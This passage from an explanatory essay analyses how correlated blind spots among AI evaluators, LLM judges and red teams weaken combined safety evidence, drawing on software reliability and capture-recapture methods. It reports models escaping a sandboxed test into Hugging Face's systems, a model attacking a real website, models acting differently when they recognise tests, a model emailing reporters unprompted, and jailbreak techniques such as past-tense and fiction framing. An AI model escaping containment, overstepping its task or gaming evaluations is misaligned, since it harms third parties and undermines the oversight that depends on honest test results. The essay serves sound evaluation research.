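In this calculation, a clean report from B, the second evaluator, would multiply the odds by 0.4 on its own. If A has already reported clean and the blind spot is 5%, B's report multiplies them by only 0.68, about the same effect as C's report would have alone. C's report multiplies them by 0.91 when it comes after the other two.

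Suppose the developer can add a fourth evaluator. One candidate is as good as A but has the same blind spot. The other is as weak as C but is equally likely to find any fault, including those in the blind spot. A clean report from the strong candidate would leave a 4.8% chance of a fault, while one from the weak candidate would leave 4.2%. The weaker evaluator is the better choice here, which is a reason to look for different kinds of evidence.

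A is still very useful because it detects 90% of faults, so the shared blind spot can't cover more than 10%. If the developer had hired only B and C, they could have shared a blind spot covering 40% of faults. Two clean reports would then have left a 28.6% chance of a fault, the same as a clean report from B alone.

### The effective number of sources

Some evaluators give an estimate rather than a verdict, such as how many hours the safeguards would cost a novice. Averaging several estimates reduces the error, but by less if the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. For n equally accurate estimates, where each pair of errors has correlation r, the average is as precise as the average of

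n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. This is the effective number of sources. The divisor is the same one that reduced AdvBench's 520 prompts to 153 when many of them shared a template, now applied to evaluators.

With a correlation of 0.2, five evaluators count as 2.8 independent evaluators, and ten count as 3.6. The total can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, however many evaluators the developer hires. That limit is five for a correlation of 0.2 and two for a correlation of 0.5.

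In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for information sources in general, assuming that the sources' errors follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources gives the same information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

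The gain from adding another evaluator can fall to zero at the second one. Suppose one evaluator's estimates have a typical error of 1 hour and another's have a typical error of 2 hours. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average gives the second evaluator a weight of one fifth and reduces the variance by 20%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the second evaluator is zero. Similarly, in the example of the 10% blind spot, a good first evaluator left B and C nothing to find.

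The effective number of evaluators can be misleading when reports are clean. With the 5% blind spot, the correlations between the evaluators' misses are 0.19 for A and B, 0.10 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. Their average is 0.11, so the three evaluators count as about 2.4, even though the chance of a fault has more than doubled. An average over all faults barely reflects the few that every evaluator misses, and those few make up most of the remaining risk after several clean reports.

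### Programs that failed together

Engineers have tested whether teams working separately make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where spare parts improve reliability because parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software fails because of design mistakes, so the benefit of extra versions depends on how independent the resulting failures are.

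In the classic 1986 test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment.

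Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such tests, given how rarely each one failed. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of the same 323 tests. If those two had failed independently, we would expect less than one joint failure in the million tests.

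Attending different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since all those found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't reliably prevent them either. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs.

The programs were small, at most 1,004 lines long, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs and did not show N-version programming to be useless. They rejected any calculation of its reliability that assumes the versions fail independently. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

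Their result is directly relevant to outside evaluation. Some engineers had proposed running two versions on many tests and assuming the output was right whenever the versions agreed, which would save the work of checking it. A reader who accepts a safety claim because two evaluators agree is doing something similar.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

One of the common faults was a mistake in geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and a student could do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student independently forgot the 180-degree case. The students later gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem had been hardest.

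In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical model in which the chance of failure varies from one input to another, because some inputs are hard for everyone. We can apply the model to evaluators by letting the chance of a miss vary from one fault to another.

Suppose that half of all faults are easy, and any competent team misses them 10% of the time. The other half are hard, and any team misses them 50% of the time. Each team then misses 30% of faults overall, so under independence two teams would both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of faults. In fact they both miss 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones, which averages 13%. In general,

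chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across faults

The variance is zero only if all faults are equally hard. Otherwise, it makes joint misses more common. The two teams in this example have no contact or common employer, and for any particular fault their successes are independent. Their reports are still dependent, because a fault that one team misses is more likely to be hard, so the other team is more likely to miss it too.

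The size of this effect depends on how widely faults vary in difficulty. In AuditBench, the AI investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on one group of planted faults and 22.2% on a harder group. If real faults were an equal mixture of those two kinds, two such investigators would both miss about 42%, compared with 40% if their misses were independent. That difference is small. The larger problem is faults that nearly every evaluator misses, with blind spots as the extreme case, where the miss rate is 100%.

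Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, so that faults that are hard for one team to find may be easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two teams' miss rates, which can be negative. If the faults that are hard for the first team are easy for the second, and vice versa, only 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of faults get past both teams, which is fewer than if the teams missed faults independently. The best second evaluator for a developer is therefore one who is good at finding the faults the first tends to miss.

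### AI judges make many of the same errors

Language models have made it easy to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the idea again. Similarly, AI evaluators now often use a language model to judge whether another model's answer was harmful or correct, and it is easy to add a second judge from a different company. It is also fairly easy to measure whether the judges' errors coincide.

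*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

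Some of the links between models would be hard to guess. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

When judges give yes-or-no verdicts, how often they are wrong on the same items matters more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Any number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

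All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

Kohli sorted the items by how much the 100 people had disagreed about them, and found that ambiguity in the sentences accounted for only about 7% of the shortfall in accuracy (13.5% with finer sorting). So the items that every model gets wrong may not look especially hard to a person, and someone reading through a test beforehand may not notice them.

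The latest models do no better on this measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where one was known to be preferable. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a 0.56 correlation, so three judges from competing companies counted as only 1.4 independent judges. On a second dataset, about safety, the judges were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority verdict only 68%.

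Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairs of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a frontier judge with a small open-weight one brought the correlation down to 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On the first dataset, though, the majority vote of the three frontier judges alone was still the most accurate, so adding less competent judges can make a panel less accurate even when it makes the panel more independent.

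Hossain and colleagues also caution against relying on the average correlation. If only some of the judges share a weakness, the measured correlation can go down while the majority verdict becomes less reliable.

Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper, faster systems called decision models, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. It tested only two decision models and could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or something else.

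None of these experiments involved red teams, and a judge that compares two answers has a much narrower job than an evaluator that investigates a model for weeks. But the experiments do show that when a judge comes from a different company, that is weak evidence that its errors are independent. They also make a 5% blind spot look quite plausible.

### Testing the same final checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Outside evaluators have often tested only the last checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

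In that July 2026 incident, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test that was supposed to be isolated. They got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Adding more evaluators to test the final checkpoint could not have prevented this, however skilled they were, because the harm came before their work began.

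Apollo Research has an interest here because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing still holds. The final checkpoint is the right thing to test if the developer claims only that the released version is safe to use. But if the developer claims that it can develop and test its models without endangering anyone, a clean report on the final checkpoint has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the product of several such ratios is still close to 1.

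The first kind of claim may no longer cover the most important risks. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Some evaluators want outside testing during training. Apollo also points out that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Testing checkpoints would not reveal a gap in that monitoring.

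### Other things that evaluators share

Limits on access can also create a shared blind spot. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and that Transluce, another of its four outside assessors, can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. If OpenAI withheld the same record from all four, they would all miss whatever it showed. Mother Jones also criticises OpenAI for giving the assessors very different amounts of time and access. That may well be unfair to some of them, but it makes their reports less likely to share a blind spot than if all four had equally narrow access.

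Evaluations are also dependent when they use the same public test set. In the earlier example, 520 clean prompts left a 37% chance that the model had a fault that one prompt in 1,000 would trigger. A second evaluator with 520 fresh prompts, all clean, would reduce this to 26%. If the second evaluator used the same public prompts as the first and the model gave the same answers, the chance would stay at 37%, even though the developer would have two clean reports to cite.

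Evaluators may also depend on the same AI grader. After the Hugging Face incident, two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI and spent six days on site. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues describe a general difficulty with AI agents, which produce far more records than people can read. If a second team had given the same records to the same model, it would probably have missed many of the same things.

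Staff training is harder to measure. Evaluators who learned the field from the same few papers and worked at the same few organisations are likely to look in the same places first. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes even though those at one university had not met those at the other.

A shared contractor can make several developers' evaluations fail together. OpenAI ran one evaluation with Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. A fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. According to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to a single issue in one test scenario.

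Someone counting those disclosures might have concluded that several tests had gone wrong, when there was only one mistake. Dependence between evaluations can also exaggerate good news. If a shared scenario is too easy to pass, several developers could get a clean result that none of them earned. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can pool scarce expertise and spread it across developers. This is efficient, but it means that evaluations of different developers will tend to miss the same problems.

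### A model that recognises every test

The worst limit that evaluators share may be in the model itself. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that the rate at which models recognised tests had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. He also reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect, which suggests that recognising a test can change what a model does.

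A faulty system that recognises half of all test campaigns halves each evaluator's detection rate. With three evaluators, the result also depends on how recognition is distributed across the campaigns. If the system has a separate 50% chance of recognising each campaign, all three evaluators miss the fault with probability 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.33, and three clean reports leave a 24.7% chance of a fault. Hiring more evaluators can reduce that chance, because each new campaign might go unrecognised.

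Suppose instead that half of all faulty systems recognise every campaign and the other half recognise none. The chance that all three miss the fault is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.514, which leaves a 33.9% chance of a fault. Adding more evaluators can never bring the chance of a fault below 33.3%.

Kaur states the general principle that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, evaluators observe only the behavior that strategy produces. Their combined evidence therefore cannot reveal more about the model than the strategy allows, however much each test could have shown separately.

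### Measuring how often evaluators miss the same faults

Listing the features that evaluators share can show where they may share a blind spot, but it doesn't measure how large that blind spot is. For AI judges, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the errors the judges have in common. The equivalent for red teams is to test them all on the same planted faults, without letting them confer, and count the faults that nobody finds.

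To show with 95% confidence that evaluators jointly miss fewer than 5% of planted faults, a developer would need to test them on at least 59 faults, with each fault found by at least one evaluator. AuditBench contains only 14 different behaviours.

Butler and Finelli reach a more discouraging conclusion about software that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures at that level of reliability, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. AI evaluators are far less reliable than that, so they could still learn a good deal from experiments with planted faults. But whoever plants the faults has to think of them first, and may have the same blind spots that the evaluators share.

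## What can overlapping findings reveal about faults that nobody found?

Evaluators can estimate how many faults they missed by comparing the lists of real faults they found, without planting any first. If two teams searched separately and found nearly the same faults, there may be few left to find. If their lists barely overlap, each team missed most of what the other found, and both probably missed many others.

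Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second batch and see what share is already marked. The faults found by the first evaluation team correspond to the marked animals, and any of those faults that the second team also finds are recaptures.

### Two red teams and 25 faults

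Suppose one red team finds 20 faults in a model's safeguards, another finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to detect half of all faults. If so, there are 30 faults in total, twice the 15 it found. The teams have found 25 different faults between them (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain undiscovered.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

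estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faults each team found, and m is the number they have in common.

Luck has a large effect on numbers this small. If the teams had happened to share 7 faults instead of 10, the estimate would be 43, and if they had shared 13, it would be 23. An unluckily small overlap raises the estimate more than an equally large surplus lowers it, so the formula tends to come out too high in small samples. With no overlap, it requires dividing by zero. Chapman's version corrects both problems:

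estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the two red teams, this gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1 = 29.5. With the usual variance formula, a rough 95% interval runs from 23 to 36. Since the teams have already found 25 faults, 0 to 11 could remain. In *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) prefer an interval because it gives more information than a single number.

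The same counts also give each team's detection rate, which evaluators otherwise rarely know. The rate is two thirds for the first team, which found 10 of the second team's 15 faults, and one half for the second. These rates may be too high for serious faults, because a developer has usually worked hardest to remove those, and any that remain may be harder to find than the faults on the lists. If serious faults were as easy to find, both teams would miss one with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and a 50% chance that one exists would fall to 14% after neither team found it.

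The method relies on faults that the teams found, so it can't help when every report is clean, as with evaluators A, B and C in the invented case. With two clean reports, Chapman's formula gives 1 × 1 / 1 − 1 = 0 faults, and it would give the same result if neither team had run a single test.

### Which way the estimate goes wrong

The calculation assumes that a fault the first team found is no easier for the second team than any other fault. When that is false, the estimate is roughly

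true total × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c)

where p₁ and p₂ are the teams' average detection rates and c is the covariance between their detection rates across faults. If the same faults are easy for both teams, c is positive and the estimate is too low.

In the earlier example, any team finds 90% of the easy faults and 50% of the hard ones, and half of all faults are easy. If there are 100 faults, two teams each find 70, and 53 of these are the same. The estimated total is 70 × 70 / 53, or about 92. Together the teams have found 87, so the estimate implies that about 5 remain, but the true number is 13. The estimate of the total is only 8% too low, but the estimate of the remaining faults is too low by more than half.

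A shared blind spot is worse. If the model in the first example had another 30 faults in languages that neither team speaks, the teams would still find 20 and 15 faults, with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 30.

The counts from two teams can't reveal this error. There are three counts (faults only the first team found, faults only the second found, and faults both found), and all three are needed to work out the total and the two detection rates. A third team brings this to seven counts and four unknowns, so the extra counts can be used to test whether pairs of teams tend to find the same faults. They still can't reveal faults that all three teams are unable to find.

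If the teams divide the work, the estimate is too high instead. Suppose there are 40 faults, 20 in how the model handles long conversations and 20 in how it handles encoded text. One team specialises in conversations and finds 18 of the first kind and 2 of the second. The other specialises in encoded text and finds 2 of the first kind and 13 of the second. We would expect about 3 faults to be found by both teams, so the estimate is close to 100.

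Dividing the work between evaluators is often sensible. The American and British AI institutes ran what NIST, the US standards agency, describes as "separate but complementary tests" on OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. This probably covered more than running the same test twice would have, but it makes overlap between the findings a poor guide to the faults that nobody found.

For a safety claim, underestimating the number of remaining faults is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the system then looks nearly free of faults. A large overlap could mean that few faults remain or that the teams think alike. A small overlap between teams that searched the same area is strong evidence that many faults remain. Capture-recapture is therefore better at refuting a claim that few faults remain than at supporting one.

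### How the method did in software inspections

Software engineers first used the method with planted faults. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces this to Mills, who proposed in 1972 that developers add artificial faults to a program before testing it. The share of artificial faults that a tester found would then be used as the detection rate for real ones. Critics replied that artificial faults are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimated number of real faults too low. In 1973 Basin replaced the planted faults with a second tester.

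In 1992 Eick and colleagues extended the method to inspections, in which several people read a document separately and list its faults. They had no document with a known number of faults, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did. This is weak support, because inspectors who had all missed the same fault would also find a low estimate plausible.

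In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. The basic capture-recapture method underestimated the number of mistakes. The researchers got closer by making separate estimates for mistakes that many readers had found and mistakes that few had found, but the result was still too low. Splitting the mistakes another way made the estimate too high.

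Briand and colleagues had better data, from 1994 and 1995, when software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center inspected requirements documents for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. Six to eight people inspected each version, which had 15 to 29 known faults, all real mistakes made while writing the documents. Briand and colleagues grouped the inspectors on paper into every possible team of two to six, estimated the number of faults from each team's findings, and compared the estimates with the true number.

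Most estimates were too low. With two or three inspectors, no estimator met Briand and colleagues' standard for use, which was a typical error of no more than 20% and no wild outliers. The best one for three inspectors was typically 27% too low, and another once gave an estimate 15 times the true number. Their earlier paper on the same data, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), puts the typical error of the better estimators at 5% to 16% with four or more inspectors, and advises against using the method with fewer than four.

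They recommend a "jackknife" estimator, which allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Its simplest form is

estimated total = S + f × (k − 1) / k

where S is the number of different faults found, f is the number that only one inspector found, and k is the number of inspectors. The two red teams found 25 faults, 15 of which were on only one list, so this gives 25 + 15 × 1/2 = 32.5. The estimated number of remaining faults rises from 5 to 7.5 with no new data.

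Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, cited the 2001 results as evidence that the estimates are "far too unreliable". His reading is harsher than that of Briand and colleagues, but it seems closer to the truth for safety claims. The estimates' errors are percentages of all the faults, including those already found. If there are 30 faults and the teams have found 25, an estimate that is 16% too low would be about 25, which would suggest that no faults remain.

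The jackknife also assumes that all inspectors are equally able. Briand and colleagues found that differences in ability hardly mattered among NASA's professionals, but they probably do matter among AI evaluators with different tools and access. Four evaluators would also have to examine the same version for the same kind of fault. OpenAI's four outside assessors might list few of the same faults simply because their access differs.

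### What AI red teams would need to record

A limited search found no published AI red-teaming study that uses capture-recapture. Some studies do collect some of the information the method requires. For example, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts "unique validated vulnerabilities", checks whether each can be triggered again, and measures how far it is from known attacks.

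The hardest requirement is a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same fault. Even with the NASA documents, inspectors sometimes found one fault in different places and described it differently, so two people had to merge the lists. Deciding whether two jailbreaks match is much less clear-cut. Suppose one team gets instructions for making a drug by setting the request in a novel, and another gets instructions for making a bomb by setting the request in a film script. These could count as two faults, or as one weakness to requests framed as fiction.

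This choice can decide the result. The first row of the table below is the original example, and the other rows show how different rules, or unchecked findings, could change it.

| How the teams count | First team | Second team | In common | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Strict rule that recognises only half the matches | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60 | 30 |
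| Broad rule that counts families of attack | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Each team adds 10 false findings of its own | 30 | 25 | 10 | 75 | 30 |
| Both teams add the same 10 false findings | 30 | 25 | 20 | 37.5 | 2.5 |

A reasonable rule would be to count two jailbreaks as one fault if a single repair stops both. This rule can be hard to apply, since retraining a model can change its response to many attacks at once. Whatever rule the teams use, they should agree on it before they compare lists, or a developer could choose the rule that gives the lowest count of faults.

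As the last two rows show, someone also has to check the findings. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Scorers of this kind catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If one attack in ten really succeeds, three quarters of the successes they report are false. Two teams that send similar prompts and use the same scorer will tend to share these false findings, which makes the overlap look larger and the model look safer.

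Each team would need to hand over its full log, including the attacks that failed and the findings it thought too minor to publish. A team that leaves out a fault because someone else has reported it removes the overlap that the method depends on. The log also shows whether a team missed a fault or never looked in that area.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. If the developer repairs the first team's findings before the second team starts, the second team can't find them again, and the estimate will be too high. With a model, unlike a document, the same prompt may also work on one attempt and fail on the next, so the teams would have to agree how often a jailbreak must succeed before it counts.

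### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies have since replaced these models, but the exchange is still a useful example of what a second set of tests adds.

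*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks or make drugs when their instructions encouraged it, and that a direct request was usually enough. In another test, GPT-4.1 managed the water supply of a fictional city during a drought. It found that luxury hotels were getting far more water than the slums and emailed reporters about it without being told to.

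OpenAI (2025) said that many of Anthropic's findings matched problems it was already working on. The Anthropic tests that went beyond OpenAI's own priorities covered whistleblowing, "spirituality and gratitude" and bizarre behaviour. When OpenAI tested the Claude models, it found that they were most vulnerable to a jailbreak that puts a harmful request in the past tense, such as asking how people used to do something. OpenAI's o3 model resisted this jailbreak better.

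Each company also ran its tests on its own models, so two sets of tests covered the same six models. Capture-recapture needs this overlap, but the published results don't allow an estimate of how many faults both companies missed, because neither company published a list of distinct faults or said which ones the model's developer already knew about. Bowman and colleagues mostly report average scores over about 1,250 conversations per model, and in a separate test they added up harm scores by category. They warn that the absolute values of the averages are not meaningful because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

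Both sets of tests found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than o3. Anthropic's auditor often got harmful answers by claiming they were for research, while OpenAI put requests in the past tense or in simple encodings. Without a rule for counting distinct faults, we can't tell whether the two companies found the same weakness or several different ones.

Some of the tests would have been unsuitable anyway. In one, OpenAI replayed on Claude conversations that its human red team had developed against particular OpenAI models, which could show whether Claude shared a known weakness but weren't a fresh search for Claude's own weaknesses. In another, OpenAI checked many apparent jailbreaks by hand and concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models came from mistakes by the automatic grader. Anthropic's set-up made it harder for OpenAI's models to use tools,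 and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations.

Bowman and colleagues say they are unsure of their tests' precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real problems that the tests find. Checking a sample of findings by hand would give the precision. To estimate recall from the exchange, the two companies would have to match their findings on the same model, one by one.

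## Can different kinds of evidence make up for one another's weaknesses?

Comparing evaluators' findings can't reveal a fault that none of them is able to find. A developer may need another kind of evidence to find it, such as training records or logs of how a model behaved in real use. How much this helps depends on what each piece of evidence is meant to support.

When several pieces of evidence support the same claim, a strong one can make up for a weak one. Suppose a red team fails to get dangerous biology advice out of a chatbot, and a search of the chatbot's training data finds no such advice. Both results support the claim that the chatbot can't give it. Each is an argument leg, a self-contained line of argument and evidence for the claim.

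In other cases, a claim divides into subclaims that must all be true, so strong evidence for one subclaim can't make up for weak evidence for another. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues has this structure.

### How doubts combine

Suppose we are 95% confident in each of four subclaims. If no two of them can be false at once, the chance that at least one is false is 4 × 5% = 20%. If the subclaims are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If a single mistake would make all four false and nothing else could make any of them false, it is only 5%.

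To be 95% confident in all four together, however they are connected, we would need an average confidence of 98.75% in each.

Two legs, or separate lines of evidence for the same claim, give less support together if they share an assumption, just as two clean reports do if the evaluations share a blind spot. Dependence has the opposite effect on subclaims that must all be true for the main claim to hold. If they tend to be true or false together, the same confidence in each leaves less doubt about the main claim.

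### Two-legged arguments in nuclear safety

In industries where software must almost never fail, engineers have for years combined separate lines of argument, called legs. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power plant in the UK. One leg concerned the quality of the development process, and the other was a direct evaluation of the finished system.

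Other arguments pair a mathematical proof with statistical testing, or back up a complicated argument with a deliberately simple one. In some arguments, the legs use the same evidence and only the analysts differ.

Bloomfield and Littlewood treat a leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim with some level of confidence. In their example, the claim is that a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands (the occasions when it has to act). A system that failed exactly that often would have only a 1% chance of handling 4,603 test demands without failing. If the system passes them all, we can be 99% confident in the claim, assuming that the test demands are independent and resemble real ones.

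If we are only 99% confident in that assumption, and cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is, the doubt about doubles:

0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0199

Running twice as many tests would reduce the doubt to about 1.01%, but no number of tests could bring it below 1%. This minimum is much higher for a red team whose prompts may not resemble real attacks. If we are 90% confident that they do, the same cautious calculation leaves at least 10% doubt, no matter how many prompts the team tries without a failure.

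Another leg can lower this limit if it relies on a different assumption. Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if their doubts multiply, so two legs that each give 90% confidence would together give 99%. This rule can count our earlier beliefs twice. Suppose we were 80% confident in the claim before seeing any evidence, so the odds that it was false were 1 to 4. A leg that raises our confidence to 90% lowers those odds to 1 to 9, which means it has a likelihood ratio of 4/9. Two such legs, if conditionally independent, give

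1/4 × 4/9 × 4/9 = 4/81

or about 5% doubt, rather than 1%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood don't expect the legs of a real argument to be independent. They cite research showing that physicists around the world were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light, even though many people had checked the measurements.

### How supportive evidence can lower confidence

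Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an argument with a testing leg and a verification leg. Verification here means proving that a program matches its specification, the document that describes what the program should do. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which uncertain quantities directly affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each. Their network has six variables:

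| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | How often the system fails when it has to act |
| Z | Whether the specification is correct |
| O | Whether the "oracle", which decides if a test output is right, is correct |
| T | Whether the tests showed any failures |
| V | Whether the program passed verification |
| C | Whether the assessor accepts the safety claim |

The test results depend on the system and the oracle, while the verification result depends on the system and the specification. The two legs are connected because the specification can affect the oracle. People who misunderstand what a system should do may also misjudge its test results.

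Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assumed that the system always passes its tests if the oracle is wrong, and that the program always passes verification if the specification is wrong. If the specification is correct, a perfect program usually passes verification and a program with any fault usually fails.

In one reasonably plausible example, adding the verification leg reduced the doubt left after testing by two-thirds. But in other cases, successful verification lowered confidence in the claim. An invented example with 100 systems that have all passed their tests shows how this can happen. The claim is again that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

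| | Perfect | Imperfect but safe enough | Fails too often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | 5 | 84 | 1 |
| Specification wrong | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Before verification, 4 of the 100 systems fail too often, so the doubt is 4%. Suppose verification makes no mistakes when the specification is correct. Of the 90 systems with a correct specification, only the 5 perfect ones pass. All 10 systems with a wrong specification pass too. That leaves 15 systems, 3 of which fail too often, so the doubt rises to 20%.

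The successful verification raised the chance that the specification is wrong from 10% to 67%. It ruled out the one unsafe system with a correct specification, but also 84 systems that were safe enough.

In this example, successful verification raises the doubt mainly because perfect programs are rare. If more than 65 of the 100 systems had been perfect, and the numbers that fail too often had stayed the same, it would have lowered the doubt. The effect also depends partly on the assumption that a program always passes verification against a wrong specification, but the doubt would still rise if such programs passed more than about 8% of the time.

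Littlewood and Wright do not say how often this happens when experts judge real systems. Their model has 12 parameters for the case where both legs succeed, and few assessors could estimate them all with confidence.

The model also shows that the dependence to look for is between mistakes in the specification and mistakes in the oracle. If verification makes no mistakes when the specification is correct, a success then proves the program perfect, so the oracle helps only by being right when the specification is wrong. Suppose the specification is wrong 10% of the time and the oracle 5% of the time. Both are wrong 0.5% of the time if these mistakes are independent, but could be wrong 5% of the time if someone copied the oracle's rules from the specification.

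An AI developer could have the same problem if it checks that its safeguards implement a written policy on harmful answers and then gives red teams that policy to score their attacks. If the policy overlooks a kind of harm, the safeguards could pass both tests because of that omission.

### Is varied evidence always stronger?

Multi-legged arguments rely on an idea that philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged it in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*.

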